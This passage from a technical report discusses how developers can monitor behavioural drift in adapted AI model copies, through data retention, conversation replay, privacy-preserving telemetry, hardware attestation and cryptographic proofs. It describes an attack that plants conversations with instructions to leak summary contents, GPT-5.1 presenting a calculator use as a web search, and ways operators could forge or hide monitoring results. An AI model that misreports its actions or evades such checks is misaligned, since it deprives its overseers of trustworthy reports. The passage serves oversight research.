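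Logs are also scattered, because the parts of an AI system often run on different machines that keep separate records. Someone has to combine these records to work out what happened. When many agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. An investigator who finds an agent's strange payment in one log may have to search another for the memory that prompted it.

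Rao and colleagues describe information sharing between organisations as immature. No central body receives reports of flaws, and people disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. Even a willing company may be unable to share its activity logs, because they can contain personal data that it can't lawfully pass on without consent, or because it has promised its business customers privacy.

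Workshop participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may deviate from them before someone acts. They also thought the field underuses the telemetry it already has. One asked how to monitor a system on an isolated, secure network, and the report leaves that question open.

The report documents experts' opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, a year before the main American developers began rewriting their rules on retaining conversations.

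### How long providers keep conversations

Anthropic now requires data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions released in November 2026. On every platform that offers these models, prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default and then deleted, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. Automated systems review the stored text. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and reviewers it approves can read it, with their access logged.

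Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the rule exists because a sophisticated attack can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The same reason applies to drift, which is also a pattern across many exchanges, as with Composer's clarifying questions.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anyone who monitors drift with secret probes has the same problem, since a provider that retains prompts also retains the probes.

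Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

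OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its strongest models, promising eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or answers after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI stores for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. The promise has never covered consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (2026). For business customers, saved conversations, files and vector stores follow separate rules, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. Many agents keep their memories in vector stores, which are searchable collections of text, so a customer with zero retention may still have a memory store on OpenAI's servers.

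OpenAI built Private Safety Processing to find patterns across requests. The system began reaching customers in September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* (2026), a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. If a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and keeps it in the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and sees only the category and severity of each alert.

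Both companies emphasise that their employees don't need to read the text. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it. Customers therefore still have to trust the company's programs. When that comparison appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Other parties may also seek access to stored text. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had not stored their logs.

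A 30-day window is long enough to catch many attacks but short for detecting drift. To compare December with June, a monitor has to score the June conversations before they expire and keep the scores. Alert counts would also remain after the conversations expire, and a steady rise in one category over several months would be worth investigating. But neither system checks for sycophancy or careless tool use.

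### Replaying real conversations

Stored conversations can also supply the test questions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

1. Take recent conversations from a model already in use, and automatically remove account identifiers and identifying details.
2. Delete the old model's last answer from each conversation.
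3. Have the new model write an answer in its place.
4. Search the new answers for bad behavior, and use its frequency to predict how often users will meet it after release.

OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior before release and checked them afterwards. Across all the releases it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* (2026) reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time.

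It would also have caught GPT-5.1 sometimes using its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, a kind of cheating nobody had been looking for. This was the only new form of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed.

Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, the model classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

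OpenAI built the method for new releases, but it would also suit adapted copies. An operator could replay last month's conversations through both the released model and its adapted copy. Both would receive the same realistic requests, and simulation errors that affect them equally would largely cancel in the comparison. However, the copy may have saved notes about the conversations being replayed, so the operator would need to restore its memory store to its state before each conversation, or replay conversations from other users.

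OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. The method simulates only a single answer, so it can miss failures that develop over a long exchange. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change the outside world. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, using the original code repository and records of earlier tool calls. A model asked to pick out the real run from the simulated one was then right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

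Neither the original developer nor an outside auditor can use this method on copies whose conversations they never receive. OpenAI tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The result is useful to auditors, but a public collection will contain little that resembles a law firm's contract reviews.

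### Grouped summaries

Many questions about drift don't require anyone to read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, now called Anthropic Insights. It reduces conversations to grouped summaries:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
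2. A program converts these answers to lists of numbers, with similar answers close together, and sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

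Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, the system sorted 94% into the right category. A privacy check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

Analysts can also colour each group by its share of refusals, which makes the method useful for monitoring drift. A fall in refusals across the whole service may only mean that users are asking about different things, but a fall within one group, such as conversations about medication doses, more likely means that the model has changed. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, summaries of about 250,000 coding conversations from a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare use before and after the release.

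The system misses the cases that matter most for monitoring drift. Step 3 removes rare behavior along with rare people, so a handful of copies that had drifted in an unusual way would never appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers, including everyone who builds products on Claude, although these operators are the most likely to run adapted copies.

The system's privacy protection has been tested but has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system that they ran themselves. They hid invented medical conversations among real public ones and assumed an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations that were likely to be grouped with the target's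 and that contained instructions to expose the group's contents.

The attack revealed the target's disease in 39% of cases when Claude models did the summarising, whereas a language model guessing from the known facts was right in 22%. Larger data sets gave better protection. In a data set of 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease of only 2% of targets, but every disease extracted was correct.

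Anthropic commissioned another privacy audit for the 2026 pilot, and the testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published summaries. An attacker would need to know something about the target and plant many conversations, so this is a poor way to spy on strangers. However, it is a realistic concern for someone whose acquaintances can see the results. They also note that a different system, URANIA, does offer formal guarantees.

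Summaries are also less anonymous when they are used for enforcement. In an October 2025 version of *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic disclosed that it uses a separate version of Clio for safety work, and that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

### Sending numbers instead of text

Local processing can protect privacy further by sending the developer only scores. The user's device or the operator's server runs the probes and scores the answers, and the text stays there. However, because the developer can't read the answers, it won't notice if the scoring program makes mistakes. A phone may also be too slow to run a good scoring program.

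A score can still reveal what a copy has stored about its user. Suppose a copy has notes about its user's drinking and answers a probe about pain relief by warning against mixing the drug with alcohol. Its score on that probe hints at those notes. Dabas and colleagues found that a stored trait such as impatience changed the settings an agent chose for its tools, so reporting those settings could reveal the trait.

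Secure aggregation hides each score from the collector and reveals only the total. Suppose three devices, A, B and C, hold the scores 1, 0 and 0. Their arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 1 = 0.

1. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, say 17 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 9 for B and C.
2. One device in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it. A sends 1 + 17 + 5 = 23. B sends 0 − 17 + 9 = −8, which is 92 on the clock. C sends 0 − 5 − 9 = −14, which is 86.
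3. The collector adds 23, 92 and 86 to get 201, which is 1 on the clock.

The secret numbers cancel when added, so the collector gets the right total, but 23, 92 and 86 look random to it. If a device loses its connection, its secret numbers can remain in the total, so working versions need a way to recover.

An exact total can still expose someone. If 1,000 devices report a total of 14 on Monday, and on Tuesday the same devices plus one newcomer report 15, then the newcomer probably sent a 1. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if

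Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every pair of data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results. In words, changing everything about one person can make a result at most *e*^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.1 that factor is 1.1, when ε is 1 it is 2.7, and when ε is 5 it is 148. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

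### 37,000 reports instead of 1,140

Randomized response is the simplest way to achieve differential privacy without trusting the collector. Each device runs one harmful probe and records 1 if its copy complied and 0 if it refused. It then sends the true bit with probability

*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

and the opposite bit otherwise. With ε equal to 1, it tells the truth 73.1% of the time and lies 26.9% of the time. Nobody can conclude much from a single report of 1, because it may well be a lie.

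The collector can still estimate the overall rate. If a share *p* of copies comply, the expected share of reports that read 1 is

*q* = 0.269 + 0.462*p*

The false bits make any change in the reported rate smaller than the real change, as an unreliable judge's mistakes do. If the real rate of compliance rises from 2% to 4%, the share of 1s reported rises only from 27.8% to 28.7%. Detecting that increase with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 37,000 reports in each period, compared with about 1,140 when devices send their true bits.

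The collector can instead receive the true bits, sum them and add noise to the total before anyone else sees it. With ε = 1, the noise is a random number from the Laplace distribution, typically of size 1 or 2. That hardly matters when the counts are around 23 and 46, so roughly 1,200 reports per period are enough. But the collector then holds everyone's true answers and could misuse them, have them stolen or have to surrender them to a court.

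Secure aggregation gives most of the accuracy of a trusted collector without requiring devices to reveal their individual numbers. Each device adds a small share of the noise to its number before hiding it. The collector sees only the total, which contains about as much noise as a trusted collector would have added. This depends on enough devices adding their share honestly.

Repeated reports weaken the protection because their values of ε add up. Someone who reports every month with an ε of 1 has a total ε of 12 after a year, which allows the probability of a given set of reports to differ by a factor of more than 160,000 depending on that person's data. Using an ε of one twelfth for each monthly report would keep the yearly total at 1, but randomized response would then need about 5.6 million reports a month, while noise added centrally would need about 4,000. Randomized response needs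 fewer people if each person is asked only once a year. Twelve separate groups of 37,000, one for each month, come to 444,000 people, which is feasible for a popular phone assistant but not for a hospital.

### Why strong privacy hides the one copy that drifted

These methods find drift that many copies share. A developer may also want to know whether one user's copy has drifted, but differential privacy strictly limits how much they can learn about it.

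Consider any test that reads the protected reports and raises an alarm about the copy. Let *S* be the set of results that trigger the alarm. Let *D*′ be the data if the copy hasn't changed and *D* the data if it has drifted. The two data sets differ only in this one user's data, so the definition applies:

Pr[alarm if the copy drifted] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[alarm if it didn't]

The probability on the right is the false alarm rate, α, and the one on the left is the test's power, so the power can't exceed *e*^ε × α. With ε equal to 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the power is at most 2.7%.

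Better statistical methods cannot overcome this limit. If ε covers everything the user sends, the limit is the same whether the copy answers one probe or 10,000. If ten of 1,000 personal copies have drifted, the best possible test at this setting finds 0.27 of them on average and raises 9.9 false alarms. Detecting 80% of the drifted copies at the same 1% false alarm rate would require *e*^ε to be at least 80, or an ε of about 4.4. An alarm could then raise the estimated probability that a particular copy has drifted from 1% to about 45%. The monitor needs this information about individual copies, but the privacy guarantee is meant to keep it from being revealed.

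The limit depends on whom the guarantee protects. If 2,000 lawyers share one adapted copy, the reports can protect each lawyer and still show that the firm's copy has drifted, because no single lawyer's data determine the result. But if the guarantee treats the whole firm as one user, the 2.7% limit applies to the firm's copy too. The problem is worst for personal assistants because each memory store belongs to one person.

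A personal device can still test itself without privacy protection, since no data leaves the device, and warn its owner about changes. That would help someone who hadn't noticed that their assistant had started flattering them. It is less promising when the owner likes the change, because a person who has spent months persuading an assistant to refuse less is unlikely to report that it now does.

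### Missing and false reports

All these calculations assume that the people who report resemble those who don't. Suppose 60% of users share telemetry, and their models still comply with 2% of harmful requests. Among the other 40%, compliance rises from 2% to 7%. The rate across all users has doubled to 4%, but the telemetry shows no change. More reports from the same 60% would shrink the margin of error around the 2% estimate without revealing the increase.

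Users who opt in may differ from those who opt out, because people with sensitive or forbidden uses have the most reason to opt out. OpenAI replayed conversations only from users who permit it, and Anthropic's pilot took its coding conversations only from consumers who had opted in. A developer can partly check for bias by comparing the two groups on facts it has for both, such as version numbers. It can also require the reports that reveal least about users as a condition of the licence and leave the rest optional.

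Some reports will be false. An operator with something to hide could program its copy to send zeros, and a rival could flood the collector with ones. Randomized response makes such tampering easier. If devices send their true bits, half of all users, chosen at random, would have to always report 0 to hide a rise from 2% to 4%. With randomized response at ε = 1, only 3.2% of users would have to do so, or about 1,200 of the 37,000. A small group is enough because the rise changes the share of 1s in the randomized reports by less than one percentage point.

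Secure aggregation also hides false reports. If a device entered 500 instead of 1, the collector would see only a strange total. Extra cryptographic checks can confirm that each hidden number is a 0 or a 1, but not that the number is true. That would require evidence that the device ran the genuine reporting program. Hardware that can sign statements about its software can provide part of that evidence.

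### Data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A probe score linked to an account can qualify, particularly if the person's memories shaped it. Replacing the name with a code doesn't exempt the score if someone can reasonably reverse the code. The law doesn't cover anonymous totals, but it usually covers collecting the individual reports behind them.

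An organisation that processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It must say what the data are for, collect no more than that purpose requires and delete them when it no longer needs them. Data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions have stricter protection, and a memory store may contain all four. Separate EU rules generally require consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for.

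OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists preventing misuse, including by monitoring what people submit, among its purposes for using personal data. It also states that the company aggregates or de-identifies personal data to analyse how people use its services. An operator that sends telemetry to the original developer needs a legal basis for sharing it, and the developer needs its own legal basis for using it. A hospital can't rely on the developer's general interest in safety to justify handing over patients' conversations. It could much more easily justify sending a weekly total of failed probes.

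These principles favour the least revealing report that is enough to answer the question, which often suits a monitor too. They conflict with good monitoring over old records. People can often require an operator to erase their data, and this can include stored memories about them in the fixed copies that testers keep for later comparison. The operator can rerun the old version without those memories, but its answers may no longer match the baseline.

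## Remote attestation

When an operator sends the original developer a test score, the developer has to trust that the operator tested the copy it uses and didn't make up the number. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can replace part of that trust. A distant party can check the statement without seeing the machine, its data or the model's weights.

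### How a machine shows what it is running

Remote attestation depends on an enclave and on hashes. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. A hash is a short number calculated from a file and used to identify it. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

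The developer's checks in the list below follow *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). For a language model, the exchange could go like this:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads into the enclave, and the program then hashes the model's weights. Together these hashes are the measurement.
2. The developer sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
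3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip.
4. The developer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches an approved value, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.

The nonce prevents the operator from sending an old report from a time when the machine was still running the approved software.

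Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests in data centres. According to Apple's description, reproduced on ComputerBase, a user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log can read it. Outside researchers can examine the logged software, and Apple provides tools for running it on a Mac.

Other companies can build similar services by combining an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor with a recent NVIDIA GPU running in a protected mode. The GPU does most of the model's arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared language models running on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the text processed per second by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard settings.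 Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but their method is simple enough for others to repeat.

### Why one approved fingerprint is not enough

Private Cloud Compute suits attestation because Apple decides when the software changes and, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, tries to process requests without keeping the data. A copy that keeps adapting gets a new hash with every update. Composer, which updates every five hours, would need about 1,750 approved hashes a year, and somebody would have to test each version before approving it.

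Hashes also can't measure how much a model has changed. Altering one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as retraining the whole model does, so a hash can't serve as the kind of drift bound that Barez proposes.

Hashing the weights alone would miss drift that comes from memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that calculates one hash for the base model and its added weights, and also ties each output to the inputs and the system prompt. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that measures models, added weights and tools before they can influence an agent. An operator would need to measure the memory store in the same way.

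A Merkle tree avoids the waste of rehashing a large store after every conversation. The system hashes each note, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. In a store of 10,000 notes, changing one means recalculating about 14 hashes. The operator can also prove that a particular note is in the store without showing the rest.

A complete measurement still contains no information about behavior. Harmless notes made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe, and a developer might well have approved the hash of every one. Researchers have long tried to attest something more meaningful than code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a signed statement about whether an agent's actions stayed within limits derived from the job its user authorised. This could expose an agent that opens files it has no reason to open, but it would miss the careless tool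 settings that Dabas and colleagues found unless somebody had written a limit for each one.

### Approving the update program

A developer could approve the released model and the program that updates it, then accept whatever the program produces. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such an approval has to cover the hash of the starting model, a full description of the training program, and a commitment to the data. A commitment is usually a hash of the data together with a secret random number. It prevents the operator from swapping the data later but doesn't reveal them.

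The enclave can also sign facts about the data. In *PAL\*M* (2026), these include how an attribute is distributed in a dataset and which program preprocessed it. A hospital could use this to show that its training records had passed through an approved filter, without sending any of them.

Training a large model entirely inside an enclave is difficult because it needs more protected memory than one enclave usually has. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Trusting What You Cannot See* by using an enclave to check only samples of the training. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, and the machine records hashes of the numbers that pass from one block to the next. Afterwards the verifier picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results.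 With this recording, fine-tuning the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B took 11–28% longer and produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for customers who don't trust their cloud company, but a developer could check an operator the same way. If the operator tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random catches it about 65% of the time. If it tampers with only one, the chance is 1%. Missing a small change matters because ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. To catch data slipped in during training, Jin and colleagues recommend checking the block that reads the data at every step.

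These checks establish that training followed the rules. An operator that runs an approved program on the Alpaca dataset will pass them all, but the model may still refuse less often than before.

### A chain of update records

The developer therefore also needs test results, and it needs to know which version each result belongs to. The operator can link them by keeping a record for every update:

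*h*(*t*+1) = *H*(*h*(*t*), update program, data commitment, test result)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(*t*) is the record after update *t*. Each record includes the one before it, so nobody can alter or remove an earlier update without changing every later record.

Suppose a law firm retrains its copy of the model every month and has reached its seventh update. The developer has agreed to accept versions that comply with at most 4% of 1,140 harmful requests. The hashes in this invented example are shortened to four characters.

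1. The enclave loads the current copy, whose latest record, *h*(6), is 4f2a.
2. It loads the update program. The program's hash, 91c0, is on the developer's approved list.
3. It reads 400 new contract reviews, adds a secret random number and hashes them together. The data commitment is c7e3.
4. It trains the copy and runs the test. The new version complies with 34 requests, or 3.0%.
5. It calculates *h*(7) = *H*(4f2a, 91c0, c7e3, 3.0%), which comes to 0b58.
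6. The processor signs the new record, and the firm sends it to the developer with the four items that went into it.

The developer has 4f2a from the month before, so it can repeat the calculation in step 5. If the firm had changed 3.0% to 2.0%, the hash would no longer match the signed one. The developer never sees the contracts or the weights, but over a year it collects twelve scores to compare with the score at release.

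The formula leaves out the new weights. The same program and data can produce slightly different weights on different machines, so the record doesn't identify the exact model that resulted. The firm could log update 7 and go on using a different model. To prevent this, the record should include a hash of the resulting copy, with its instructions and the root of its memory store. An enclave that serves the copy can then report the same hash whenever the developer asks. After the unrequested retraining in Irregular's experiments, such a report would have contained a hash with no matching record.

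An operator could also go back to an old version and start a second chain from it. Both chains would be valid, and the operator could show the developer only the better one. A public log that accepts only one successor to each record makes this harder. Running 1,140 probes after every conversation is impractical, so the operator can record the memory's new root each time and add a test result after every thousandth note.

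In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a chain of this sort that records every training step. Each entry covers the model before the step, the data, and the model after it, and the system replays a random sample of steps to check them. To save time, it multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result instead of the full weights. The multiplication makes it hard to hide a change to only a few weights. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

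A developer could also use their chain to check whether a particular text, such as one of its secret probes, had leaked into an operator's training data. The practical version's weakness is that it relies on a deliberately scrambled program, rather than an enclave, to sign the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't take this program apart or imitate it, but a determined operator can study the whole program on its own machine.

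### Running the test inside the enclave

The fourth step in the law firm's update also has to hide the test questions from the firm and the model from the developer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a procedure for two parties who don't trust each other. The enclave starts from a public program and creates an encryption key, which the auditor uses to send in the test and the model's owner uses to send in the weights. Neither can read what the other sent. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that hidden code in the test or the model can't interfere with the measurement. It releases one overall score, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

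When someone later uses the model, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the hash and the audit score, so a user can confirm that the answer came from the version that received that score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. Speed was a bigger problem. If each of the law firm's 1,140 answers were 200 tokens long, the test would take about 34 hours in this enclave and 19 minutes on the GPU. Measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that newer GPUs have removed most of that penalty, at least for models that fit the hardware.

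The design does not yet cover systems with memory. To protect users' privacy, each session starts in a fresh enclave with nothing saved, so the audit covers the model without its memory. To include it, an operator would have to load a copy of the memory store along with the weights and add the store's root to the signed result. The enclave should also sign a score for each behavior instead of a single overall score, since the separate scores would reveal little more.

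### Proofs that don't rely on a chip

Cryptographic proofs offer similar assurance without an enclave. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights, and each answer comes with a proof that those weights produced it. The proving program turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers, and the checker tests random combinations of those equations. A single false step in the calculation makes almost every combination fail. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

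Until recently these proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which yields one token. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to check that a provider or an attacker hasn't swapped the model. Its test case was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, or 1,000 in nine seconds. That still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

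Proving every conversation would be impractical, but a drift test is small. If each of 1,140 probes filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, one GPU could produce the proofs in about three hours. The operator must first commit to the new weights, which takes 39 minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A law firm could do this every month, but a product that updates every five hours would be generating proofs most of the time.

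*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a FlashProve proof by default covers only the most likely next token. An optional FlashProve setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words. It proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them took. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights. This rules out long-term use by a firm whose weights may contain traces of its clients' documents.

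Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number and normal versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two points on standard knowledge and maths tests when converted to whole numbers. None of these tests measures refusals, so an operator who served the whole-number version would need to record a separate baseline for it.

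*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the normal arithmetic and proves a random sample of the calculation, allowing for rounding. The commitment covers hidden system prompts as well as weights. However, at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work. Song aims to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. But a small change can alter the result of a refusal test, because replacing the first few words of a harmful answer may turn it into a refusal.

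Proving the training itself remains much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves every step of fine-tuning a language model, but only when the operator trains a small set of added weights. *zkLLMPoT* proves a test result instead of the training. The operator commits to the model's weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so the operator can't train the model to answer them. Longer training doesn't make the proof longer. But the operator sees the questions, so the auditor can use them only once, whereas Schnabl and colleagues' enclave keeps them secret.

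The table compares the measured costs. The figures come from different hardware and can't be compared precisely.

| Method | What a valid result shows | Largest model measured | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inside an enclave | This model got this score | 8 billion weights, compressed | 2.2 times the price without the enclave |
| Spot checks of fine-tuning | Training probably followed the agreed data and settings | 14 billion | 11–28% more training time |
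| Signed chain of training steps | Each recorded step probably followed the declared program | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| FlashProve | This committed model chose this token | 400 billion, 17 billion in use per token | 70–95 times the GPU time |
| Sable | This committed model wrote this reply | 32 billion | 41–50 times the computing time |
| Proof of a test result | This committed model got this score | 13 billion, main operations only | 131 seconds to prove |

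### What attestation reveals and whom it can shut out

Attestation keeps the most sensitive material (conversations, training data and weights) on the operator's machines and sends the developer only hashes, signatures and scores. The signed reports are also small enough for security staff to inspect before they leave a closed network.

Hashes can still reveal private values when the text is short, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* claims that they reveal nothing about those values. Someone who suspects that a memory store contains the note "User has diabetes" can hash that sentence and see whether the result matches. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this, as in the data commitment. The chain also shows when and how often the operator updates its copy, which a company might prefer to keep from a supplier that is also a competitor.

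The signing key creates another privacy problem. If each chip has its own key, the signature identifies the machine, and a series of reports from a personal device can become a record of its owner's activity. Apple's service avoids identifying the user because the server attests to the phone, while the phone uses what *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) calls anonymous authorization. In drift monitoring, the user's device has to attest instead. A trusted intermediary could check the chip's key and issue an anonymous pass in its place. But a chain of updates would defeat this, because each record contains the previous one, which links all the reports from the same copy. That link is the purpose of the chain for a company's copy, but for a personal assistant it means choosing between anonymity and a continuous history.

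Attestation also lets the developer withhold updates, or access to an online tool, from any device whose measurement isn't on the approved list. This would block owners who had removed the safety instructions, but also those who had fixed a bug or turned off telemetry, because a hash shows only that the software differs. Some phone apps already won't run on devices with a modified operating system. To avoid punishing harmless changes, the developer would need a quick way to test and approve owners' modified versions.

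### Attacks on protected hardware

An attested report is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that can extract these keys. The attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory to read the traffic (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. They also showed that an attacker could use such keys to compromise the protected mode of NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI models without any protection.

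According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix because its design was never meant to withstand physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either.

That position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre, where the main worry is malicious software. It is a serious problem for drift monitoring, because an operator that runs a copy in its own building has unlimited physical access to the machine. With a stolen key, it could sign a perfect score for a model it had never tested. A developer should therefore give more weight to reports from machines in a large cloud company's data centre, where the operator can't touch the hardware and the cloud company has little reason to help it cheat. Most operators lack the skill or motive for such an attack, and attestation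 still protects against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. But every enclave would then hold the weights and the questions, so breaking any one would expose them. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on a secret inside a chip. The few hours of GPU time they need may be justified for a monthly test of an operator with both the means and a reason to cheat.

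### Operators who decline

A developer that keeps its weights secret can make attestation a condition of using them by delivering the model encrypted and releasing the key only to an enclave that runs an approved program. If that program includes the chain of records, the operator can't update its copy of the model without adding to the chain.

A developer that releases open weights can't enforce attestation, because the downloaded model runs without an enclave or a report. The operator can ignore a request for attestation without consequence unless a contract requires it or a regulator or customers demand it. The operator could also keep one well-behaved copy in an enclave for the developer to check and use another for its real work, since attestation can prove what the reporting machine is running but not that the operator has no other machines.

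## Contracts, licences and law

A developer can require test scores or attested reports from an operator by contract. The contract has to specify what the operator must provide, and the developer needs a way to detect a breach. When a copy of the model runs on the operator's own machines, detecting a breach is usually harder than specifying the terms.

### What an agreement can require

The table lists seven duties that would help a developer keep track of drift.

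| Duty | What the operator agrees to do | How the developer might notice a breach |
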